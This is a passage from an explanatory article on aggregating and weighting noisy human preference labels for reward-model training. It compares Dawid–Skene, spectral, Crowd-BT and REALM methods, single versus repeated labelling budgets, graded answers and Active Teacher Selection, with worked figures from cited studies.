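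With more raters there are more equations than unknowns, and in real data they conflict slightly. The method therefore looks for one number per rater such that the products of these numbers match the whole table of covariances as closely as possible. In matrix algebra this is the table's leading eigenvector, which gives the method its name. (It needs one outside assumption, that most raters are better than chance, because the votes would look the same if every rater's accuracy p were really 1 − p.)

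The numbers then serve as weights, 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for each weaker rater. This ratio of 4 is lower than the ideal 5.4, so five weaker raters who all disagree with the expert can outvote them, when it should take six. This lowers accuracy only slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points in a panel with exactly five weaker raters. A team can also use the resulting labels as the first guess for the Dawid–Skene procedure, where Parisi and colleagues found them a better starting point than majority-vote labels.

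The method needs many overlapping labels when raters are weak. The standard error of an estimated covariance is about 1/√S, where S is the number of pairs that both raters judged. The covariance between the two weaker raters is 0.04, and estimating it with a standard error of half that size takes about 2,500 shared pairs. The covariance between the expert and either weaker rater is 0.16, which takes about 160 shared pairs to estimate with the same relative precision.

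### Crowd-BT

The Dawid–Skene procedure and the spectral method treat each pair as a separate question. Crowd-BT, which Chen and others published in 2013, also uses the fact that the same output can appear in several pairs. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each output has a score and the chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference in scores. Reward models make the same assumption. Crowd-BT adds one number η for each rater:

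probability of choosing output 1 = η × σ(s₁ − s₂) + (1 − η) × σ(s₂ − s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores, and σ is the function in the reward model's penalty. A rater with η = 1 follows the scores, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η = 0 consistently goes against them. If output 1 scores one point higher, a rater with η = 1 picks it 73% of the time and one with η = 0.9 picks it 69% of the time. The method fits the scores and the η values together, so a rater who often contradicts the emerging scores loses influence over them.

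This lets Crowd-BT assess a rater on pairs that nobody else judged. If other raters prefer output A to B and B to C, a rater who prefers C to A looks less reliable. The scores can become unstable when comparisons are sparse, so Chen and others add an imaginary perfect rater who compares an imaginary output with every real one twice, preferring each once.

The model has several later variants. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one that multiplies the score difference by a separate factor for each rater, which amounts to an individual β. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes rater quality in a Bayesian version. All of these methods suit data in which a few outputs or models are compared many times. In most preference data, each output appears in only one pair, so there are no chains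 of comparisons to check a rater against.

### Crowd-PrefRL's simulated crowds

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested the spectral method on preferences between short clips of a simulated walking robot. They generated 100 random crowds of simulated raters at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15). Most of the raters had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% an earlier study had found among people. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and more accurate than the best single rater in nearly all of them.

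Most of the gains over majority vote were between 0 and 4 percentage points, and they were larger in crowds whose members differed more in skill. Chhan and colleagues also trained robots on the labels of two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, the spectral method had about 4 points less error than majority vote. Robots trained on its labels did better in all three tasks, and in two of them they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the gap between the robots was much smaller. Each comparison is based on six runs, because the researchers excluded the two best and two worst of ten.

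The simulation suits the spectral method well. Every rater labelled every pair, which few developers could afford. For any given pair of clips, the simulated raters also made their mistakes almost independently, so no crowd shared a weakness, such as misjudging fast-moving robots. The results show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, and that it then improves modestly on a simple vote for crowds of this kind.

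### REALM and single labels

Methods that compare raters with one another can't work if each item has only one label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, compare each rater with the language model in training instead. REALM assumes that a label follows the model's current prediction with probability w and is otherwise a random guess:

probability of a label = w × the model's probability for it + (1 − w)/K

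K is the number of possible answers, and w is a measure of the rater's expertise that the method learns during training. Suppose K = 4 and a rater gives a label to which the model assigns a probability of only 5%. The label has 64% of its usual effect on training if w = 0.9, but 2% if w = 0.1. As the model learns the patterns in the good labels, raters who contradict those patterns lose influence.

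Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated labels for multiple-choice questions so that they could control how good each rater was. In the hardest version, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time, with one label per question. The table gives the average test accuracy of the language models, small versions of Flan-T5, on five sets of questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Labels treated alike | REALM | Correct labels |
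|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 33.6% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| 250 million | 42.6% | 53.1% | 58.0% |
| 780 million | 47.1% | 64.4% | 70.7% |

Someone who guesses on a four-way question is right 25% of the time, so a rater who is right only 10% of the time is misleading rather than "near-random", as Ghiasvand and colleagues call the two weak raters. On the one set of two-way questions, such a rater picks the wrong answer nine times in ten. Ordinary training taught the largest model to pick the wrong answer most of the time too, and its accuracy on that set was 26.3%, against 76.5% with REALM. Without that set, REALM's average gain for the largest model falls from 17 points to 9. When two of the three raters were good, its average gain across all five sets was only 3.3 points.

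Their main evaluation used real crowd labels for text classification, taken only from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels. On Wikipedia comments that might contain personal attacks, REALM raised the 250-million-parameter model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% with one label per comment. With every label available, accuracy was 93.5% for REALM, 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority vote. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference, as one would expect.

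None of these labels were preferences, and preference labels are a hard case for REALM because they usually have only two options. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so it is difficult to tell a weak rater from a strong one who disagrees with the model. On the two-way questions, REALM estimated the good rater's expertise at about 0.3 instead of 0.9. It still ranked the raters correctly, but accuracy depended on how fast the expertise values could change during training. The 250-million-parameter model was right 41% of the time at a slow setting and 66% at a faster one.

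### Where weighting fails

Weighting raters helps little when they are about equally good. Abramowitz and Mattei cite Baharad and others, who found that the best weights barely improve on equal ones when raters' accuracies follow a bell curve, and that the benefit depends on how widely the accuracies vary. Even when accuracies vary widely, weighting can fail because there is too little data or because raters make the same error.

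A rater's weight can be far too large when it is based on only a few labels. A new rater who gets three test pairs out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and a weight of ln(1/0), which is infinite, so this person would overrule everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus 1/2, but it can't make full use of one very strong expert. Even with accurate estimates, five raters who are each right 60% of the time could outvote someone who is right 99% of the time, when it should take twelve.

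A Bayesian estimate is a better compromise. If we start by treating every accuracy as equally likely, a rater who gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 4/5 and a weight of 1.39. This removes the infinite weights, but a team still needs enough evidence to tell which raters are more accurate. In a project like Bai and colleagues', where about 20 people supplied 80% of the labels, the team could assess those 20 well but would have little evidence about the rest.

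**Missing identities.** Every method here requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Chhan and colleagues point out that several public preference datasets, including Bai and colleagues', omit this information. Without it, nobody can add the weights afterwards. Storing an anonymous rater number with each label preserves it with almost no effort.

**Separate weights by subject.** One weight per rater is too crude for someone who judges code well and poetry badly. One version of REALM gives each rater a separate weight for each subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it with three raters who were each reliable on only one of three question sets. It raised the largest model's accuracy by 6 to 12 points, depending on the kind of errors the raters made. However, separate weights need more labels, because the team must estimate each rater's skill in each subject.

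**Shared errors.** Raters who make the same mistakes agree with one another, so methods that estimate skill from agreement can overrate them. Suppose the longer answer is better on 60% of pairs. Five raters each pick the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever its quality, so each is right 58% of the time. A sixth rater ignores length and is right 90% of the time. Given enough data, both Dawid–Skene and the spectral method will reverse these accuracies, estimating 90% for each of the five and 58% for the sixth.

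No analysis of the votes alone can fix this, because the six raters' votes look exactly as they would if the real question were "which answer is longer?" and the sixth rater were bad at answering it. A simple majority would also follow length here, so the weights do little further damage to the labels, but they give the team a false reason to dismiss its best rater.

Parisi and colleagues show that the spectral method can resist a group of raters who push a common wrong answer, provided the group is small enough. In the simulated REALM test, two of the three raters were bad. When all three labelled every question, Dawid–Skene did worse than training on the raw labels on all five sets, scoring 19.4% against 44.9% on one set of science questions. It gave more weight to the two bad raters because they agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the good one, even though they had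 not colluded. On a four-way question, two people who are usually wrong will choose the same answer 28% of the time, and each will agree with the good rater only 12% of the time.

Specialists who notice an error that everyone else misses will also look unreliable, because they disagree with the majority. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 raters of a hopping robot, 11 of whom wanted it to run forward and 4 of whom wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the two goals conflicted, the spectral weights of the two groups separated at about zero, so the four had little or no say in the labels. Those four had different values and were not mistaken, but the same pattern could have appeared if they had been the only ones to judge correctly. When a group of raters with low weights agree with one another, their labels are therefore worth reading before they are discarded.

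A team can avoid penalising a minority by scoring raters on whether they agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues propose combining four measures of consistency, including whether a rater gives the same judgement at different times, after a change of wording and with the answers in reverse order. A team could average the measures, or take the lowest so that one bad result disqualifies a rater. It would then multiply the rater's contribution to the reward model's penalty by the score. A lone specialist would keep full weight, but so would the five people who always prefer the longer answer, because they are consistent too. To detect them, the team needs some pairs for which it knows the better answer from another source. Those five would be wrong nine times in ten on pairs where the shorter answer is known to be better.

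## Several labels on each pair, or one label on more pairs

Most preference data has one label per pair, so there are no votes to weight. Training the reward model still averages the labels. The model scores every answer with the same parameters, so a label on one pair also changes the scores on similar pairs.

Suppose each of 100 pairs has one answer with an outdated fact and one with the current fact. A different rater labels each pair, and each rater is right 75% of the time, so about 75 labels will be correct. A reward model that recognises what the pairs have in common will learn to score the current answer about 1.10 points higher, and so rank all 100 pairs correctly, including the 25 or so with wrong labels. Combining labels across pairs in this way works like a vote, but it helps much less with an unusual pair that resembles no others, and it fails if the wrong labels have their own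 pattern that the model can learn.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how this averaging works when language models learn to solve maths problems from right-or-wrong rewards. In batches of practical size, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One batch contained 76 problems with a wrong label, and the combined update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random did not change the direction of the average update, but flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, turned it in the wrong direction. Their labels were not human preferences, but a reward model also shares its parameters across examples.

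### 12,000 labels, spent two ways

A developer who can afford 12,000 labels could put one on each of 12,000 pairs, or put three on each of 4,000 pairs and take the majority. If each rater is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, the first option gives 12,000 labels that are 75% accurate, and the second gives 4,000 majority labels that are 84% accurate.

To compare them, count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average label then counts for 2p − 1, which is 0.5 at p = 0.75. Over n labels the useful part adds up to n(2p − 1), while the random part grows only with √n. The ratio of the two is proportional to (2p − 1)√n, and squaring it gives a simple measure of what a set of labels is worth:

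worth = n × (2p − 1)²

If a perfect label counts as 1 and a coin flip as 0, the 12,000 single labels are equivalent to 3,000 perfect labels, and the 4,000 majority votes are equivalent to 1,891.

| Accuracy of each rater | 12,000 single labels | 4,000 majorities of three | 2,400 majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 480 | 350 | 320 |
| 0.75 | 3,000 | 1,891 | 1,509 |
| 0.9 | 7,680 | 3,565 | 2,319 |

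At p = 0.75, the first label on a pair is worth 0.25. Two more labels on the same pair raise its worth to 0.47, a gain of 0.22, while labeling two new pairs once each would add 0.5. Keeping only unanimous pairs, as some guides recommend, is worse still. About 1,750 of the 4,000 pairs would remain, with 96% of their labels correct, and together they would be worth about 1,500.

The formula is an approximation that assumes accurate and inaccurate labels add the same amount of random variation. This is roughly true if most of the variation comes from differences between pairs and not from rater error. Wilson and colleagues' measurements fit this assumption, because even two updates computed from correct labels on different problems pointed in noticeably different directions.

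Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, derive the same expression for a related problem, choosing the better of two classifiers using noisy labels. If one classifier is more accurate by a margin ε, the probability of failing to identify it is at most exp(−n(2p − 1)²ε²/2). With the same number of labels, taking a majority of three for each example leaves a third as many examples, so it improves this bound only if it multiplies 2p − 1 by more than √3, or about 1.73. The actual factor is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1.5. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per example is best for any sufficiently large budget, and a numerical search over nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception.

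Their result assumes that new examples cost little compared with labels. This usually holds for preference pairs because a language model can write two more answers cheaply, but the assumption fails if people have to write the prompts or hold long conversations first. At p = 0.75, three labels per pair become the better choice once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label.

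### What an expert's label is worth

By the same measure, a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.64, and one from a rater who is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04, so one expert label equals 16 of the weaker ones. A majority vote needs 41 of the weaker raters to match the expert on a single pair. Fewer labels are enough when each goes to a different pair, because no single pair has to be labelled as reliably as the expert would label it.

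| Accuracy of the crowd | Crowd labels equal to one expert label at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 |

These numbers are also break-even prices. If crowd labels cost $1 each and are right 60% of the time, the expert is worth hiring at up to $16 a label, but if they are right 80% of the time, the expert is too expensive at $2. An expert who costs ten times as much per label as the crowd is better value only when the crowd's accuracy is below about 63%. Preparation costs favour the expert, who needs fewer pairs. If each pair costs $1 to prepare, the break-even price against the crowd at 60% accuracy rises from $16 to $31.

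The number of crowd labels that one expert label is worth also depends on how hard the pairs are. Suppose the expert's accuracy of 0.9 and the crowd's 0.6 apply to pairs with a quality difference of Δ = 1. An expert label is then worth about six crowd labels on pairs with twice that difference, and about 29 on pairs that are almost equal. A developer who pays for experts gets the most from them on close pairs, although the reward model learns less from each label on those pairs, whoever judges them.

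*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found that the better buy depended on the budget. If the formula were exact, it would be the same at every budget. The study trained a language model on yes-or-no questions, using high-quality labels at a notional $1 each and weaker labels at $0.10. The best share of weak labels was 100% with $65 to spend, about 90% with $257, about 30% with $1,025 and zero with $4,097. The model's accuracy rose from about 70% to 87% across these budgets.

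Mallen and Belrose explain that weak labels are the cheapest way to teach a model the basics of a task, but that once it has learned most of what it can from them, money is better spent on good labels. Their weak labels all came from one small language model, so many of the errors were probably shared, and buying more of its labels could not remove them. Labels from many people might stay useful for longer.

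In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a much larger project, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a starting set barely improved the reward model. Training on 290,000 pairs from a curated collection was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Fewer than 20 trained raters worked on the project for about nine months, and software checked most of the pairs. Curation affected both which pairs were used and how accurate their labels were, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy alone helped.

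### Tests on a fixed budget

Researchers compared single and repeated labels long before they trained chatbots on preferences. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves a guarantee for a method that estimates workers' reliability while it trains a model. For yes-or-no questions and equally good workers, the guarantee is strongest with one label per example if each worker is right at least 82.5% of the time. This threshold is a property of the mathematical bound, though people sometimes read it as a minimum standard for single labels. In the paper's experiments, one label per example was also best at much lower accuracies.

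Their method first trains a model on the raw labels. It then treats the model's predictions as provisional answers and estimates each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agrees with them. It then retrains the model, giving more weight to the reliable workers' labels. Two rounds were enough. The Dawid–Skene procedure can't estimate workers' accuracy when each item has only one label, because that label is always the majority answer.

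This difference changed the best number of labels. In one simulation, each worker had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise guessed among ten kinds of image. With a fixed budget, a version of Dawid–Skene did better with five labels per image than with one. Khetan and colleagues' method did best with one label, and that combination gave the lowest error of all. Repeated labels are therefore useful for finding out who is reliable, as well as for correcting individual answers. If half the raters are always right and half toss coins, a label is worth 0.25 on average when the team treats all raters alike. The average rises to 0.5 when the team knows which raters are which, a gain equal to doubling the budget.

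Khetan and colleagues also used real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked the objects they saw. When the total was fixed at 35,000 sets of labels, using one worker per photograph again worked best.

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) used the same budget of 12,000 labels as the example above. It compared 12,000 examples with one label each against 4,000 examples labelled by a majority vote of three. The comparison covered four language tasks, including spotting offensive posts and answering questions about news articles, and three kinds of model, from a simple word-based one to a network with 750 million parameters. Single labels gave higher scores every time. On offensive posts, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the averages were 58.7 and 56.9.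 Using the best available labels for all 12,000 examples would have raised the single-label scores only to 82.0 and 59.6, so label errors were lowering them only slightly.

They also tried a compromise, in which they labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples the model fit worst. This scored 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks, slightly better than single labels alone. A method that used no repeat labels but added a layer to model the errors scored slightly higher still, at 81.8 and 59.2. These models are now old and small, but the comparison is still one of the few to hold the number of labels fixed and use real human disagreement.

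Not every test favours single labels. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to a set of handwritten digits and found that as the errors became more common, relabelling old examples became more valuable than labelling new ones. The formula for a label's worth does not predict this because it assumes that the model averages over its labels. A model does not do so if it memorises wrong labels, or if there are so many wrong labels that it fails to learn at all.

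Repeated labels also help when the aim is to predict how people's opinions will split. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) replaced 5,000 singly labelled examples in a training set of several hundred thousand with 500 examples labelled ten times each, which kept the total number of labels the same. On one set of sentence pairs, the error in the model's predicted split of opinion fell from 0.80 to 0.18 on a standard measure. Its accuracy against the majority of 100 people rose from 60% to 69%, but its accuracy against the older labels for the same test questions fell from 67% to 65%. The 500 examples came from the same collection as the test questions, and the model was trained on them last, so some of the gain may have come from training on similar questions.

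### Single labels for training, agreed labels for testing

The most relevant recent experiment is in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each pair of replies from real conversations, three raters each chose the more engaging one. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data and tested each model twice, once using a single random label for each pair and once using only pairs on which all three raters had agreed.

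| Training data | Labels needed per pair | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new labels | 0 | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 3 | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 3 | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 1 | 60.2% | 71.0% |

On the unanimous pairs, all three training sets worked about equally well, although the single labels would have cost a third as much. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, gave similar results, with accuracies between 72.1% and 72.9%. The experiment did not test the effect of spending the savings on new pairs, so if anything it understates the case for single labels. But Nie and colleagues warn that engagement is a matter of taste, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

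Training raised accuracy by about four points on the test with unanimous pairs, but by about one point at most on the test with single labels. Nie and colleagues conclude that agreed labels are essential for measuring improvement. Noisy labels do hide progress, because a test whose labels are right with probability q multiplies any real gain by 2q − 1. At q = 0.65, a four-point gain would look like 1.2 points. The unanimous pairs were probably also clearer, with more for the model to learn.

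The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, though, because the agreed test needed three labels for every pair, including the discarded ones. Dorner and Hardt's theorem implies that spreading the same number of labels over three times as many pairs, one per pair, would usually show more reliably which of two models is more accurate. Single labels understate the size of the improvement, but a large enough test still ranks the models correctly. A team that wants to know how accurate a reward model is, and not just whether it beats the last one, needs cleaner labels.

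The best number of ratings per item also depends on what the test measures. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, using real ratings of toxic, offensive or unsafe text. One rating per item gave the clearest result for some combinations of dataset and measure, while others needed 100. Measures of how well a model matched the spread of raters' opinions tended to need many ratings.

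They also found that tests need more labels when the same people rate many items. For simple accuracy on a set of social media comments, 500 labels seemed enough when the simulation ignored who had given them. When it accounted for each rater having labelled a batch of 20 comments, the number rose to 2,500. Raters carry the same habits from one item to the next, so each rater's labels are not fully independent, even if every item has only one label.

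### What pooled labels do to the scores

A reward model trained on single labels usually still scores the better answer higher, but the gap between the scores can be badly distorted. Suppose again that half the labels come from raters with β = 4 and half from people clicking at random, and that the reward model exactly fits the labels at each size of quality difference.

| True difference Δ | Score gap from the careful raters alone | Score gap from the pooled labels |
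|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.10 |

However bad an answer is, the people clicking at random still choose it half the time, so it gets at least a quarter of all the labels. The better answer's share therefore can't exceed 75%, and the score gap can't exceed ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Small gaps shrink by half, and almost all large ones end up close to 1.10. Adding more raters from the same mixture would only make the reward model's estimates of these gaps more precise.

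Overlapping comparisons can restore some of the lost information about the size of quality gaps. Suppose a poor, a good and an excellent answer are each one point apart in quality, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and two steps of 1.05 can't add up to a total of 1.10. The best fit is two steps of 0.74, so the excellent answer is again twice as far above the poor one as the good answer is. Most preference data has few such overlaps, because each answer usually appears in only one pair.

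If every pair goes to the same mixture of raters, the share of labels for the better answer still rises with the true difference. The reward model therefore learns larger gaps for larger differences and ranks answers in the right order on the kinds of pair that the raters judged. The order can be wrong when different raters see different pairs. Suppose correctness adds 2 points to an answer's quality and clarity adds 1. Raters with β = 0.5 judge the pairs that differ in correctness, and raters with β = 4 judge those that differ in clarity. The reward model learns to give 1 point for correctness (0.5 × 2) and 4 points for clarity (4 × 1), so it scores a clear but wrong answer 3 points above a correct but clumsy one.

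No rater in this example is worse than chance, but collecting more labels in the same way would not help. Assigning both kinds of pair at random across both groups of raters would put the learned values in the right order, at 1.86 for correctness and 1.40 for clarity. A developer risks this kind of error by sending technical questions to one supplier and everyday conversation to another, then pooling the results.

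Even when every rater sees every kind of pair, the reward model can also rank a new pair in the wrong order if one answer has a single large advantage and the other has several small ones. Suppose tone, layout and fluency are each worth 0.5 points and correctness is worth 2. A correct answer should then beat a wrong one that has all three smaller merits, by 2 points to 1.5. But with the half-careful, half-random mixture described earlier, the reward model learns about 0.80 for each small merit and 1.10 for correctness. If it adds these values, it scores the wrong answer at 2.41 and the correct one at 1.10.

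### Ten raters or a hundred

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when more people supply the same amount of data. Their raters compared short clips of simulated robots running or hopping. The researchers drew labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people, keeping the total number of pairs the same. They trained a reward model on each set and then trained robots on its scores.

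The robots did worse as the number of raters grew, both with a standard reward model of the latest type and with two simpler ones. Their results hardly changed with Yuan and colleagues' own design, which has four scoring modules and a router that sets the weight of each for a given clip. With 10 raters, the new design and the standard one performed almost equally. With 100, the robots averaged 84.3 over six tasks with the new design and 77.4 with the standard one.

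So adding raters can harm a reward model even when the amount of data stays the same. In Snow and colleagues' small experiment with headlines, more raters had seemed to help, perhaps because the workers' biases partly cancelled out.

Yuan and colleagues believe that their raters had different ideas of good movement, such as stability or speed, and that each scoring module could specialise in one of them. Their data do not establish this, because the larger pools may have contained more careless people. The router also receives only the clip, not the rater's identity, so the model gives a clip one score even when two people disagree about it. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of the labels at random, their design kept 88% of its original performance, against 74% for the standard model. Since the design also handles random errors better, its steady results with 100 raters can't show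 whether the raters disagreed about what they wanted.

### Graded answers

Asking raters how much better an answer is could recover some of the information that a simple choice loses. Many developers already ask this, but they don't always use the replies. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team let raters choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better", then treated the first two as the same in training and discarded the pairs given the other two.

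Liu, Pan and colleagues turn each reply into a number z between 0 and 1 and use it in the reward model's penalty:

penalty = −z × log σ(score gap) − (1 − z) × log σ(−score gap)

Here the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. A plain choice sets z to 1 or 0, which gives the ordinary penalty. A tie sets z to 0.5, which pulls the scores together. If "slightly better" sets z to 0.75, it pulls the gap towards 1.10, reducing the gap if it is already larger.

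They compared plain choices with three and five grades, training two small reward models on each. On RewardBench, a separate set of test questions, the more finely graded labels gave higher accuracy:

| Type of label | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact preference probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

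Most of the improvement came from replacing a plain choice with three grades. On questions like those in training, the differences were under one point. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of labels fixed and varied the share of ties. Moderate shares improved accuracy on questions like those in training by one or two points, but the effect on RewardBench was small, positive in some cases and negative in others. Models trained only on ties performed at or below chance.

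These experiments used simulated labels rather than human ones. A large reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels at random so that their average matched it exactly. If 60% of people prefer the first answer in a pair, a plain label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.24. With five grades, the simulated label is 0.5 two thirds of the time and 0.8 one third of the time. This has the same average but a variance of only 0.02, so one graded label is as precise as the average of twelve plain ones. Real raters would match that precision only if they knew roughly how the rest of the population would vote.

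Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. They did not test whether people can judge this. Raters who use the top grade too freely would make the labels noisy again, as they are with a plain choice between two answers, and raters who pick grades at random would still pull the scores closer together.

There is a little evidence that people's grades carry information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices after three days, but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. If a person's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, a label's worth is twice the repeat rate minus 1, or 0.48 for "much better" and 0.17 for "slightly better". Dropping the "slightly better" labels would have removed 39%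 of the 75 repeated judgements but only about 19% of their combined worth. With just ten participants, these figures are very rough, but they suggest that a developer should give "slightly better" labels less weight in training rather than discard them.

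## Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also choose who will judge each pair before paying for the label. Giving zero weight to a rater who guesses keeps that rater's vote from affecting the result, but the developer has still paid for it. To choose well, the developer has to know something about the raters in advance, and learning that takes labels too.

### The hidden utility bandit

Freedman and colleagues formalized this choice as the hidden utility bandit, a name that comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines, sees what each pull pays, and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. In the hidden version, the gambler sees which item a machine delivers but can learn what it is worth only by asking raters to compare items.

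The learner knows the possible items, the machines (or "arms"), and each rater's β and price. It doesn't know the items' values or how often each arm delivers each item. At every step it does one of two things:

- It pulls an arm, sees the item, and collects the item's value without seeing it.
- It asks a rater, pays the price, and sees which of two randomly drawn items the rater prefers.

The goal is the highest total value over time, with later steps counting for less.

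In the main example, a system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student who finds some types of paper more relevant than others:

| Conference | Application papers (worth 8) | Benchmark papers (worth 5) | Theory papers (worth 1) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

The system can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first guesses at random, and the second is hardly better and would prefer an Application paper to a Theory paper only 51.7% of the time. The third is almost never wrong. None of them charges a fee, but the student reads nothing on days when the system asks a question.

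### How Active Teacher Selection decides

Freedman and colleagues' method for solving the problem, Active Teacher Selection or ATS, repeats four steps:

1. Assign a probability to every combination of item values and arm contents on a finite list.
2. For each possible action, simulate many futures that are consistent with those probabilities. At the end of each simulation, estimate the remaining value by assuming that the learner will keep pulling whichever arm then looks best.
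3. Take the action with the highest expected total.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. A careful rater's answer changes them a lot, and a guesser's answer doesn't change them at all.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the learner does later. If the system recommends conferences at random, the student gets about 5.1 points a day, so a day spent asking loses about that many. Knowing that ICLR is best adds about 1.5 points a day, so a single question that revealed this would make up the loss within four days.

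The researchers tested ATS on 20 versions of this task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. ATS earned the highest total and learned the most accurate values. The main competing methods explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the values once, and then kept choosing the conference that looked best, much as developers collect a batch of labels and then train on it. ATS queried the professors less than these methods did at the start, but continued to query them occasionally throughout. When the researchers raised the professors' fees, ATS queried them less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

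The clearest evidence for choosing raters comes from a version of ATS that could decide when to ask a question but not which professor would answer it. The professor was picked at random, as in ordinary RLHF, and this version usually failed to identify the best conference. However, two of the three professors were almost useless, so random assignment wasted about two thirds of the questions. Random assignment would do less harm in a pool of reasonably good raters.

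The comparison with the batch methods is harder to interpret. Those methods took their estimates from the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers are nearly random. Puzzlingly, the versions with 100 and 200 steps of exploration still found the best conference about as often as ATS did. The experiment didn't include a method that always asks the best professor, so it doesn't show that ATS is better than that simple rule.

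### The vaccine trial

The second example replaces the professors with COVID-19 tests. A symptom survey costs $1.20 and has a β of 0.36, an antigen test costs $42 and has a β of 1.32, and a laboratory RT-PCR test costs $62 and has a β of 2.54. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and their average values, based on patients' symptoms, are 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. The trial should find the best vaccine and keep infections low while it runs.

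ATS did both. The batch methods found the best vaccine but ran too many expensive tests. Another method picked an arm at random for every patient and never tested anyone. It earned slightly more than ATS but never learned which vaccine worked best.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random method came out ahead because it avoided the cost of testing. The fees can explain little of this, since even the RT-PCR test costs only 0.31 points in the model. Losing a step to each test matters more, because a random arm would have earned about 6.1 points in that step. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, as in the conference experiments, a learner that spends its first 21 steps on tests can't catch up with the random method, even if it uses vaccine A from then on. Choosing raters carefully is worthwhile when the developer will use what it learns for a long time.

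### Estimating β

ATS needs each rater's β, which a team can estimate from the raters' choices. A rater's log odds of picking the better item are βΔ, so the ratio of two raters' log odds on the same pair is the ratio of their βs. If one rater is right 90% of the time on a pair and another is right 60% of the time, the first rater's β is about 5.4 times as high. To find the actual values, the team needs a pair with a known Δ.

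In a simulation with two raters whose βs were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 after 1,000 random steps, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate. It is enough to tell these two raters apart, but not to tell a β of 0.01 from one of 0.2. Real raters are harder to measure because a person who sees the same pair a hundred times will remember their last answer, so a team would have to use many different pairs with similar, known differences in quality.

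Errors in β also affect who gets asked. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, which would lead the system to consult some groups rarely. So far the method works only for small problems, because it keeps a probability for every entry on its list, which would be impossible for a reward model with billions of parameters.

### When a less careful rater is more informative

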